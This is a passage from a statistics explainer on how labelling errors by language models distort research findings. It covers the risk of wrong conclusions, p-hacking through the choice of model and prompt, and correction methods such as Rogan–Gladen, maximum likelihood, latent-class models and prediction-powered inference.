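| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
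| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

The smallest Llama model did little better than random labelling. Larger models missed fewer real differences and reversed fewer of them, but they produced false findings about as often as small ones. The rate of false findings was between 26% and 33% for all 18 models.

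Random labels gave only 8% false findings, because labels that contain no information seldom differ between two groups. The models' higher rate suggests differential error, as does a second comparison. The team created artificial labels with the same F1 score as a model's but with errors scattered at random. For several models and tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than the artificial ones.

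Journal readers mostly see significant results, and how many of those results are wrong depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose human labels would show a significant difference for only 20 of 100 hypotheses. At GPT-4o's average error rates, its labels would produce about 21 false findings from the other 80 hypotheses and about 14 significant results from the 20, one of them in the wrong direction. Human labels would therefore contradict about 22 of the 35 significant results.

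The risk also varied greatly between tasks. For GPT-4o it was 2% for detecting humour in Reddit posts and 7% for deciding whether a congressional bill concerned the economy. It was 49% for judging whether a news article leaned left, right or centre, and 52% for recording from a child's essay where the child expected to live at 25. The risk is high for the last task, even though it sounds easy, because there are only 489 essays. Each regression therefore has little data, and small labelling errors can change the conclusion.

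### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues ran a further regression on about 1.4 million of these results to see what predicted a wrong conclusion. Together, their predictors explained only 15% of the variation. The next table divides that 15% among the predictors.

| Predictor | Share of the explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the original analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
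| The task | 20.8% |
| Distance from the significance threshold | 10.2% |
| The model's F1 score on the task | 7.7% |
| The model | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included worked examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed or short | 0.01% |

Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold of 0.05. When the human labels gave a p value just above it, the models' labels produced a false finding almost 70% of the time. This is partly because a tiny change in the labels can move a p value from 0.06 to 0.04. But error rates stayed high far from the threshold too, so a very small p value doesn't guarantee that a finding is real.

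More accurate labels lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion, though the benefit depended on the task. When a model's F1 score was below 0.5, the risk was usually above 40%. One task was to label whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife. Some configurations reached an F1 score of 0.93 on it but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

The two rows on prompts compare broad styles, neither of which reliably prevented wrong conclusions. The exact wording still mattered, because a model's best and worst prompts for the same task differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. The benefit of a better prompt appears in the table under the F1 score.

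The study also found no relationship between the risk and how well human annotators agreed with each other. The evidence for this is thin, because the team had removed the items on which annotators disagreed, leaving only five tasks with less than perfect agreement. If the finding is right, researchers cannot assume that a task is safe for a model just because people find it clear-cut.

### How far to trust the 31%

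The study's main weakness is that its reference verdicts are also noisy. Suppose a difference estimated from human labels is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a p value of 0.03. If a model had platform A's error rates from the earlier example in both groups, using its labels would shrink the estimate by 15%. The estimate would then be about 1.8 standard errors from zero, with a p value of 0.07. The study would count this as a missed finding, although the two estimates are close.

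For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues tested whether the human-labelled and model-labelled coefficients differed by more than chance would explain. They did in 61% of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts, but in only 45% of its false findings. The remaining cases may be small shifts across the significance threshold, or the data may have been too limited to show a real difference. Counting only wrong verdicts with a clearly different estimate lowers GPT-4o's error rate from 31% of hypotheses to roughly a fifth, a more cautious figure. A correct verdict did not guarantee an accurate estimate, since the coefficients also clearly differed in 28% of GPT-4o's correct verdicts.

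In a second check, the team treated each conclusion from the human labels as uncertain. They estimated the probability that each effect existed, drew a new set of "true" effects from those probabilities 1,000 times, and recalculated the risk each time. The overall risk hardly changed on average, but GPT-4o's rate of false findings rose by about 12 percentage points. Its missed findings and reversals fell, because some of the effects it had "missed" probably never existed.

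The hypotheses are not a sample of those researchers test. About half use information that came with the dataset, such as an author's gender or party. The team generated the others automatically by splitting texts by keyword, by length or at random. A random split cannot create differential error, so these splits probably lower the rate of false findings. Splits by keyword or length may raise it, because the keyword can affect the model's labels or the model can make more mistakes on long texts. Every regression had a single yes-or-no explanatory variable, so the study did not test analyses with several controls or with the model's label as the explanatory variable.

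Texts in real studies may also be harder to label. Besides removing the items that annotators disagreed about, the team left out the neutral requests in its two politeness tasks, which halved the number of texts and meant the models only had to tell polite requests from impolite ones. The datasets were also public, so the models may have seen some of the human labels during training.

The study may overstate the risk for current models. The models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. The team also limited each answer to 20 tokens, or word fragments, which was too few for a model to reason before choosing a label. Increasing model size reduced risk by a shrinking amount, but this doesn't show how a new generation of models would do. The Llama models' risk fell by 14 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and by another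 5 between 8 billion and 70 billion.

### Changing only the prompt or the model

Ludwig and colleagues compare the estimates themselves, so their experiments avoid the problem of the significance threshold. They also include two somewhat newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. These are small versions of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, and their low prices make them attractive for labelling very large numbers of texts.

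In the first experiment, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company concerned. They used nine prompts. Two were basic and differed only in answer format, four told the model to adopt a role such as a finance expert, and three told it to think carefully or step by step. The researchers then regressed the company's stock returns over the next one, five and ten days on the labels, controlling for earlier returns and the model's assessment of how important the news was.

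The headlines and returns were the same every time, so any difference between the 45 combinations of model and prompt came from the labels and the models' ratings of importance. The coefficients differed in size, sign and significance. Without human labels, we can't tell which combination was closest to the truth, but estimates that contradict each other cannot all be right. Some of the changes in sign may be only small changes in the estimate. Stock returns are very noisy, and if the true effect over ten days is close to zero, a small change in the labels can reverse the estimate's sign.

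In the second experiment, Ludwig and colleagues had human labels to compare with the models' labels. Annotators who had trained for a full academic term had sorted bills in the US Congress by policy topic. The researchers had four models label 10,000 of these bills with a range of prompts. They then related the topics to facts about each bill, such as the sponsor's party, the sponsor's voting record and whether the bill began in the Senate.

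They drew 5,000 of the bills at random, calculated the coefficient from the uncorrected model labels, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The target was the coefficient from the human labels on all 10,000 bills. Most combinations gave substantially biased estimates, and for many, the 95% confidence intervals contained the target far less than 95% of the time. This is stronger evidence than checking whether the two sets of labels agree on statistical significance, because an estimate close to the target isn't counted as an error just because its p value is 0.06.

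### Do newer models agree?

In 2026, strong models still disagreed enough to change a study's findings. Economists who study AI and jobs often ask a language model to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then relate the ratings to labour market outcomes. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same tasks and scoring rules. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

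Yin and colleagues then used each model's ratings to compare how outcomes had changed for more exposed and less exposed groups. For individuals, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was significantly negative with one model's ratings and positive but insignificant with another's. These two results do not directly contradict each other, since the second is compatible with no effect, but a researcher who had used only the first model would have reported that AI exposure did harm.

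*Benchmark Illusion* found that models with similar test scores can differ in ways that meaningfully affect scientific conclusions, so researchers cannot avoid the problem by choosing among them.

The same problem affects the grading of AI systems. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much of the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of grading model, or judge, and how much from the prompt and the items. Leaving out the interactions between them, the variance of an average score is roughly

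variance between items / number of items + variance between prompts / number of prompts + variance between judges / number of judges

In a study with one prompt and one judge, adding items reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the study estimates a share of 20%, and the choice of judge and prompt typically moves the result by two percentage points. With 500 items, the usual standard error, which covers only sampling, is 1.8 points, and the full one, which also covers the choice of judge and prompt, is 2.7. With 50,000 items, the usual standard error falls to 0.18 points but the full one is still 2.0, so the reported interval is 11 times too narrow.

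Messing's first application was AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three judges graded 141 answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Judges also disagreed about particular answers and responded differently to changes in the prompt, which brought the judges' total share to 73%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the full ones.

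Prompts can matter much more when they affect the format of the answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, four prompts gave average scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to reply with a letter, and many of the answers were cut off before the model had chosen one. Messing excluded that prompt, but counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%. Someone who reads only the final scores could easily mistake cut-off answers for a lack of knowledge.

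Messing also simulated coverage with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. With one judge and one prompt, the usual 95% interval had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but only 78% at 2,000. The target was the average over three judges and five prompts, not the human votes. The shortfall therefore reflects how much one configuration differs from that average, and doesn't include any bias that all the judges share.

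### Choosing a configuration after seeing the result

So far, the researcher has picked a configuration without knowing what result it would give. But someone who wants a particular result can try many configurations and report only the one that gives it. This is a form of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. P-hacking usually involves changing which variables or cases enter the analysis, but here, as Baumann and colleagues point out, the researcher changes the data, and the finished paper looks the same as one by an honest researcher.

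They counted how often at least one configuration in their study would have given the wrong result that such a researcher wanted.

| Aim | Any of the 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best models, with two prompts giving the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a false finding | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| Hide a real difference | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Reverse a real difference | 68.3% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

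The 94.4% figure is high largely because so many configurations were tried. If 90 configurations each had an independent 5% chance of a false finding, at least one would produce a false finding 99% of the time, even if the labels were worthless. Real configurations are not independent, since they label the same texts. The reversals with the seven best models are more worrying. Random errors in otherwise informative labels would almost never produce a significant result in the wrong direction, yet for a fifth of the real differences, one of these models did so with some prompt.

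Requiring the same result from a second prompt is a weak safeguard. As the last column shows, a researcher who can choose both prompts could still produce a false finding for 59% of the hypotheses that human labels did not support.

Trying many configurations is also cheap. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 for all their labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which covered about 145,000 texts and several prompts for each task. Hiring team after team of human coders until the labels gave the desired result would be slow and expensive, and the coders would know it was happening.

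A researcher can do the same thing without meaning to deceive, by revising a prompt until the results look sensible. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists other choices that change a model's output, including the answer format and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. It argues that traditional preregistration cannot prevent this kind of p-hacking.

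AI developers can also select favourable results. According to Messing, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released its Llama 4 models, and published only the highest score. Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest of 27 noisy scores will on average be about two standard deviations too high.

Messing estimated how many points the developer would gain from this on the site's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, when each model has 3,464 votes. With human voters, the gain would be about 10 points. If a single language model with a single prompt replaced the voters, it would be 41 points, enough to make a model look as though it would beat an equally good rival 56% of the time. Averaging over three language models and five prompts would cut the gain to 7 points.

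## Can error rates, or agreement between models, correct the result?

A researcher who knows how often a model makes each kind of mistake can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. Solving the earlier formula for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it for screening tests in 1978. The numerator is the share of comments the model flagged minus the share it would flag if none were hostile. The denominator is the share it would flag if all were hostile minus the share it would flag if none were.

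The model flags 26% of comments on platform B. The correction gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80, or 20%, which is the true share. It also corrects platform A's 22% to 20%, so the false gap between the platforms disappears.

This works only with each platform's own error rates. If the researcher used platform A's specificity for B, her corrected figure for B would be (0.26 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 24.7%. The corrected gap would be 4.7 points, larger than the original four. Using the average of the two platforms' specificities for both would give a gap of 4.8 points. Applying any single pair of error rates to both platforms enlarges the gap, because the correction then divides it by a number below one. A researcher comparing groups therefore has to estimate error rates separately for each group.

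The share of hostile comments in the validation sample doesn't have to match the share in the collection, since sensitivity is measured only on hostile comments and specificity only on civil ones. Precision, the share of flags that are right, does depend on how common hostile comments are. It is 69% on platform B, but would be 32% if only 5% of comments were hostile and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Sensitivity still differs between collections if the hostile comments are blatant in one and veiled in the other. It also changes with the model and the prompt, as *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* notes, so an error rate published for one combination may not apply to another.

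### How precise is the corrected share?

Statisticians call the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, Youden's J. Dividing by J removes the bias but enlarges the noise. The error rates are also estimates, and their uncertainty belongs in the confidence interval. A standard approximation is

variance ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + s² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J²

Here p is the observed share among n model-labelled comments, s is the corrected share, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. The validation sample contains m₁ hostile and m₀ civil comments. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating the error rates.

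Suppose the model labels 5,000 comments, 20% of which are hostile, and people label a separate random sample of 500.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Standard error if the rates were known | Standard error with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 3.5 points | 11.5 points |

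The human-only estimate from the same 500 comments has a standard error of 1.8 points. The correction therefore does not improve precision with the second model, and with the third the researcher would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model's labels. Labelling millions more comments would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated specificity. The formula also leaves out the direct estimate of the hostile share that a random validation sample provides. Likelihood methods and prediction-powered inference include it.

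The correction can produce impossible answers for rare categories. If the model flags 3% of comments and its estimated specificity is 0.95, the corrected share is −2.4%. The researcher can report zero, but her estimate of specificity is still too imprecise for a category this rare.

### More than two categories

With several categories, the researcher needs the full confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to items in each true category. Suppose 30% of headlines are good news, 50% neutral and 20% bad, and the model labels too many headlines neutral.

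| True category | Labelled good | Labelled neutral | Labelled bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Neutral | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Bad | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The model's labels will be 23.5% good, 62% neutral and 14.5% bad. Each of these shares is a sum over the true categories. For instance, the share labelled good is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.235. This gives three equations with three unknowns, and solving them recovers the true shares of 30%, 50% and 20%. In matrix terms, the researcher multiplies the model's shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix.

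The number of error rates to estimate grows quickly with the number of categories. Three categories have six free rates, and a codebook with 20 policy topics has 380. A validation sample of 1,000 bills would supply fewer than three bills per rate. If the model confuses two topics so often that their rows in the matrix of error rates look alike, the matrix is almost impossible to invert. A small change in the rates can then move a large share of the estimated total from one topic to the other.

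### Correcting a regression

In a regression, the errors may vary with several variables at once. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) gives an example with 448,000 comments from news sites. Google's Perspective classifier identified toxic comments with 92% accuracy, but it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. When the researchers regressed Perspective's labels on likes and identity disclosure, likes had a small negative effect on toxicity. With human labels, they detected no effect.

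In a review of 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 that used automated text classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, and one corrected its results.

Calibration is one way to correct a regression. The researcher uses the validation sample to estimate the chance that each item truly belongs to the category, then puts that chance into the regression in place of the label. In the earlier example of replies on platform B, 69% of flagged comments and 2.7% of unflagged ones are hostile. Replacing the labels with 0.69 and 0.027 raises the estimated effect of hostility from 6.7 replies to the true value of 10.

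Calibration assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the outcome once the true category is known. If the wrongly flagged comments are on heated topics and average 20 replies, the uncorrected estimate is already too high at 12.9, and calibration raises it to 19.4.

Multiple imputation treats the missing reference labels like unanswered survey questions. The researcher fills them in at random, using probabilities estimated from the validation sample, and runs the regression. She repeats this many times and combines the results. The probabilities also have to depend on the outcome, which here is the number of replies. If she fills in 69% of flagged comments as hostile without looking at their replies, the estimated effect is about 5.3, which is worse than the uncorrected 6.7, because the random filling-in mixes up hostile and civil comments a second time. Using replies to estimate the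 probabilities fixes this, because a flagged comment with many replies is more likely to be hostile than one with few.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues prefer maximum likelihood, which handles the labels and the regression in a single calculation. For each comment in the replies example, the researcher writes down a product of three probabilities:

P(replies | hostility, other variables) × P(model label | hostility, replies, other variables) × P(hostility | other variables)

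The first factor is the regression she cares about. The second describes the model's errors, which may depend on any variable she includes. The third describes how common hostility is among different kinds of comments, and she doesn't need it if the label is the outcome. For each comment in the validation sample, she enters whether it is hostile. For every other comment, she calculates the product of the factors twice, once as if the comment were hostile and once as if it were civil, and adds the results. Software then searches for the coefficients that make the whole dataset most probable.

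TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with between 1,000 and 10,000 items, 100 to 400 human labels and classifiers that were 72% to 74% accurate. Maximum likelihood was the only method that approached the right answer in all four of their scenarios. In one, the errors in an explanatory variable varied with the outcome, and the uncorrected coefficient had the wrong sign. Imputation handled errors in explanatory variables but not in outcomes. (The paper's summary table lists it as working for random errors in an outcome, but the simulation found a bias that more human labels did not remove.)

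| Method | Human labels needed | Assumption about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen or confusion matrix | Enough to estimate the rates in every group | Rates are the same in the validation sample and the collection, group by group |
| Calibration | Items whose other variables are known | Errors are unrelated to the outcome, given the true category and the other variables |
| Multiple imputation | Items whose outcome and other variables are known | Errors may vary with any variable, if the imputation model captures how |
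| Maximum likelihood | Items whose outcome and other variables are known | Errors may vary with any variable, if the error model captures how |
| Pseudo-likelihood | None, if someone has published the error rates | Errors do not vary with the other variables |

Pseudo-likelihood, the last method in the table, puts published error rates into a similar likelihood. It was biased in all four scenarios, and it overstates precision because it treats the published rates as exact.

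Because maximum likelihood is flexible, the researcher must choose the error model. If she leaves out a variable or an interaction that affects the errors, the estimate will be biased. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest testing whether other variables help predict the model's label once the true category is known. With a few hundred human labels, though, this test can easily miss a difference large enough to matter. Maximum likelihood also did little better than human labels alone when errors in the outcome varied with an explanatory variable, unless the dataset was large.

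### When the human labels come from somewhere else

Most of these regression methods need reference labels for items in the study itself, and economists often have none. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron, 2026) describes a study that inferred charitable donors' race from their names. The study measured the classifier's accuracy using voter registration records from North Carolina, which include people's self-reported ethnicity but not their donations.

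Battaglia and colleagues developed a correction for this situation, which they applied to the job postings described earlier. It needs only the share of all items that are false positives. With one yes-or-no label and no other variables, their formula comes down to

corrected coefficient = uncorrected coefficient × [1 + false-positive share / (r × (1 − r))]

where r is the share of items with a positive label. The formula assumes that false positives and misses are about equally common, and that the errors are unrelated to both the control variables and the part of the outcome that the regression leaves unexplained.

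On 4,050 test texts, the remote-work classifier made 39 false positives (about 1% of the texts) and 34 misses. The formula raises the coefficient by only 5% if 28% of postings offer remote work, as in the test set, but by 33% if 3% do, because false positives then make up a large share of the few positive labels.

Across 1.27 million US job postings from January 2022, the correction raised the average size of the coefficients from 0.226 to 0.337. The outcome was the logarithm of wages, so these figures correspond to pay differences of about 25% and 40%. Only 17.3% of the uncorrected coefficients fell within the corrected confidence intervals.

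These results apply a single false-positive rate of 1% to every occupation, because a test set of 4,050 texts is too small to estimate a separate rate for each of hundreds of occupations. If the classifier mistakes truck drivers' jobs for remote ones less than 1% of the time, the correction will overstate the link between their pay and remote work. The change from 0.226 to 0.337 shows that a 1% false-positive rate can matter a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that 0.337 is right.

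To judge whether a study needs correcting, Battaglia and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive share multiplied by the square root of the number of items. For the remote-work classifier, this product is about 1 with 10,000 postings and about 10 with a million. In their simulation of 25,000 items, the product was also about 1. Although the model mislabelled only 1.2% of those items, the uncorrected intervals contained the true coefficient about 5% of the time. After correction with 1,000 human labels, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

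Christensen and colleagues reach a similar correction by simulation. They adapt the bootstrap, in which researchers generate many artificial datasets from their own results to see how far the estimates stray. For each artificial item, the team generates two labels, one representing the truth and the other the model's label, with errors at the measured rates. They create outcomes from the first label and run the regression on the second. The usual bootstrap uses the same labels for both steps, so nothing is mislabelled and the bias does not appear. If the artificial estimates average 10% below the coefficient that generated them, the original estimate is probably about 10% too low as well.

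This version allows false positives and misses to differ in frequency, but it still assumes that the error rates do not vary with the other variables, and it is designed for small errors. On platform B, where shrinkage is severe, it would raise the estimated effect of hostility from 6.7 replies to about 8.9, still below the true effect of 10. It falls short because the simulation measures how much the already shrunken estimate of 6.7 shrinks, rather than how much the true effect shrank.

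### Correction with no human labels at all

Battaglia and colleagues also propose estimating the labels and the regression jointly, which can work without any human labels. *ValidMLInference*, a free Python package that implements their methods, includes a demonstration with 1,000 artificial items. Half receive a treatment that raises the outcome by 2, and 20% of the treatment labels are wrong. The uncorrected estimate is 1.21, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.36. The joint method does not need the error rate as an input and gives 1.83, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.04.

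The information comes from how the outcomes are distributed. In this example, outcomes average 1 without the treatment and 3 with it, with bell-shaped noise around each average. The items labelled as treated therefore form a large cluster around 3 and a small one around 1, and the size of the small cluster indicates how many labels are wrong. Real outcomes such as wages or replies are often skewed. A long tail of unusual values can look like a second cluster, and the method may then change labels that were right.

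The joint method is easier to justify when researchers understand how the measurement error arises. Battaglia and colleagues reanalyzed the diaries of 916 chief executives, which economists had turned into an index of management style and related to company sales. With the full diaries, the usual method and the joint method both gave a coefficient of 0.40. When they kept only a tenth of each executive's recorded activities, the usual estimate fell to 0.21, with an interval that included zero, while the joint estimate was 0.44. The noise here came from counting a limited number of activities, which probability theory describes well, but there is no comparable theory of when a language model will mislabel a text.

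Christensen and Hansen (2026), in *Performing Valid Inference with AI/ML-Generated Covariates*, explain how to apply these corrections with the package. Their two examples are the link between pay and remote work, and the response of long-run interest rates to the sentiment of statements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The corrections assume that a model's labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, and the second example shows how demanding this assumption can be. If a model has learned from news coverage that markets fell after a certain statement, it may label that statement as gloomier than its words justify, and its errors would then be related to the outcome.

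Researchers can drop the assumption that the errors are unrelated to the outcome if they accept a less definite answer. *Econometric Inference with Machine-Learned Proxies* (2026) does this, combining the main dataset with a validation sample or published error rates. The data may then fit a range of coefficients, which the method reports. In the replies example, the same error rates produced estimates from 5.4 to 12.9 for the same true effect, so error rates alone often cannot narrow the answer to a single number.

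### Treating models as a panel of raters

Another approach replaces human labels with more model labels. Medical researchers have long used latent-class models to study diagnoses when nobody knows which patients are truly ill. The method infers the true category, which is hidden or "latent", from the pattern of agreement between raters.

Suppose three models label every comment as hostile or civil. Their answers can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are the hostile share and each model's sensitivity and specificity. The researcher can solve for all seven if each model does better than chance and the models' errors are independent. Independence means that, among comments of the same true category, one model's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Any agreement beyond what chance would produce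 must then come from the comments' true categories.

Many researchers run one model several times instead. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether such runs are independent. They asked seven open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every answer ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments.

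The runs were far from independent, because a model that misjudged an answer once usually misjudged it again. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same item, then

effective number of ratings = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent runs. More runs would add little, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Repeating runs averages out random variation in the answers but doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently.

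A standard latent-class model treats this consistency as accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted one in 42 settings, each a combination of language model, prompt and half of the benchmark. It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42. Its 95% intervals for the rate at which a language model accepted wrong answers never contained the value calculated from human labels.

They then built a version that allows for correlation. Each item gets its own chance of a positive judgment, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The distribution's average is the model's sensitivity for truly positive items and one minus its specificity for the others. An extra parameter, ρ, sets how widely the chances vary, and estimating it requires at least five runs per item.

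This beta-binomial model did much better. On the balanced half of the benchmark, about 90% of its intervals contained the human-based value, both for the share of right answers and for the rate of false acceptance. But the intervals for false acceptance averaged 53 percentage points wide, so they often did little to narrow down the rate. On the harder half, 57% of the intervals for false acceptance contained the human-based value.

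The results depended heavily on J, the gap between how often a model accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

| J | Average error in the estimated share of right answers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 2.7 points |

So the method works well when the model is already good at the task, and a researcher needs some human labels to find out whether it is. Those labels are also the best way to reduce the error. In the 35 settings where J was positive, adding human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error from 12.2 points to 2.7. The team chose those items so that their share of right answers matched the whole set, which makes the result look better, but a simulation with random selection showed a similar pattern. Zhang and Martinez recommend prediction-powered inference or design-based supervised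 learning for estimating a share when a random sample of human labels is available.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Using several different models should help more than running one model repeatedly, but developers train their models on much of the same text and often with similar methods. If this leads the models to misread the same comments, using several models has the same problem as repeated runs. By the formula above, ten models whose judgments had a correlation of 0.5 within each true category would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

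Suppose three models each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on platform B. The effect of combining them depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

| | Errors are independent | Errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on which all three agree | 73% | 100% |
| Hostile share by majority vote | 21.7% | 26% |
| Hostile share by a standard latent-class model | 20% | 26% |

The models agree more in the second column, where the answer is worse. If all three flag the same friendly slang as hostile and miss the same veiled insults, the latent-class model will estimate an error rate of zero for each of them. The model labels alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which 26% of comments really are hostile and every label is right.

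Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If each item has one right answer and two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. In the study of occupations' exposure to AI, agreement between models was as low as 57%. At that level, two models disagree on 43% of the items, so the less accurate one must be wrong on at least 21.5%. A researcher can therefore show cheaply that labels are unreliable by running a second model, but agreement between the models would not show that the labels are reliable.

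### Rebuilding the text from the label

In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen (2026) proposes a check that uses the original text instead of a second set of labels. The paper appeared in a Federal Reserve Board staff research series and does not state the Fed's position. She doubts that human labels are always a good standard, because people get tired, change their approach as they go, and bring their own views. She also cites an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers use language models for such tasks, so the labels they submit may come from a model.

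In her procedure, a model first labels a passage, for example as positive news. The researcher then has a model write many new passages from that label and measures how close they are in meaning to the original. To set a threshold, she generates passages from the label, treats each as the original, and repeats the comparison. If the original passage scores lower than 95% of these generated ones, she rejects the label.

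Two preliminary tests guard against a circular result. When the model reads back a passage written from a label, it has to assign that same label, and passages written from different labels have to differ clearly in meaning. In Hansen's examples, larger and more recent models passed these tests more often.

Hansen identifies one kind of error that would pass every test. A model might label positive texts as negative and negative texts as positive, then make the opposite mistakes when writing. She considers this very unlikely, because the two biases would have to cancel exactly.

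A more ordinary error could also pass. Suppose a model classifies friendly slang as hostile. Asked to write a hostile comment, it might produce insults that closely resemble the slang. It would label these insults as hostile, and they would differ clearly from its civil comments, so it would pass both preliminary tests. The slang would then pass the main test with the wrong label. The procedure can detect labels that have little to do with a text, but it is much less able to detect a model that applies a different definition of the category from the researcher's. It also accepts or rejects each label instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, so a researcher who wants to correct a share or a coefficient still needs error rates from another source.

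## How does prediction-powered inference work?

A researcher with a random validation sample can correct a share without estimating sensitivity or specificity. She calculates how far the model's labels are from the human labels on average, then adjusts the result by that amount. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name, usually shortened to PPI, and designed it to work with predictions from any machine-learning system. For a share or an average, the formula is

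PPI estimate = average model label on the other items + average of (reference label − model label) in the validation sample

On platform B, for example, 20% of comments are hostile and the model flags 26%. The researcher has 5,000 comments and picks 500 at random for human coders to label, which leaves 4,500 with only a model label. A typical sample contains 100 hostile comments, of which the model misses 10, and 400 civil ones, of which it wrongly flags 40. Each miss counts as +1 and each false positive as −1, so the correction, averaged over all 500 comments, is (10 − 40) / 500, or −6 percentage points. The estimate is 26% − 6 points = 20%.

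The human coders alone would also have found 20% in that sample. PPI helps when the sample is unusual. Suppose that, by chance, it contains 110 hostile comments, so the human-only estimate is 22%. With its usual error rates, the model flags 99 of those and 39 of the 390 civil comments, or 27.6% of the sample. It flags only 26% of the other 4,500 comments, a sign that the sample has too many hostile ones. The correction is 22 − 27.6 = −5.6 points, so the PPI estimate is 26 − 5.6 = 20.4%.

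The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is. Over repeated random samples, the average model label equals the share of comments the model flags, and the average correction equals the true share minus the flagged share. Adding the two cancels the flagged share and leaves the true share. This would hold even if the model labelled comments by coin toss or got every one wrong, though a bad model makes the estimate less precise.

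The argument depends on how the researcher chose the validation sample. If she took it from platform A, where the average correction is −2 points, she would report 24% for platform B. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives as the first assumption of PPI that the items with and without human labels must come from the same population. The model must also not have learned from the validation labels, and the researcher needs the model's input for every item. Changing the model halfway through would also make the method invalid.

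### How precise is it?

With n human-labelled items and N others, the variance is

variance of (reference label − model label) / n + variance of model label / N

On platform B, the model gets 10% of labels wrong and the average error is 6 points, so the variance of the errors is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The variance of the model's labels is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. The standard error of the PPI estimate is √(0.0964 / 500 + 0.1924 / 4,500), or 1.53 points, compared with 1.79 for the human-only estimate. PPI narrows the 95% confidence interval from about ±3.5 points to ±3.0.

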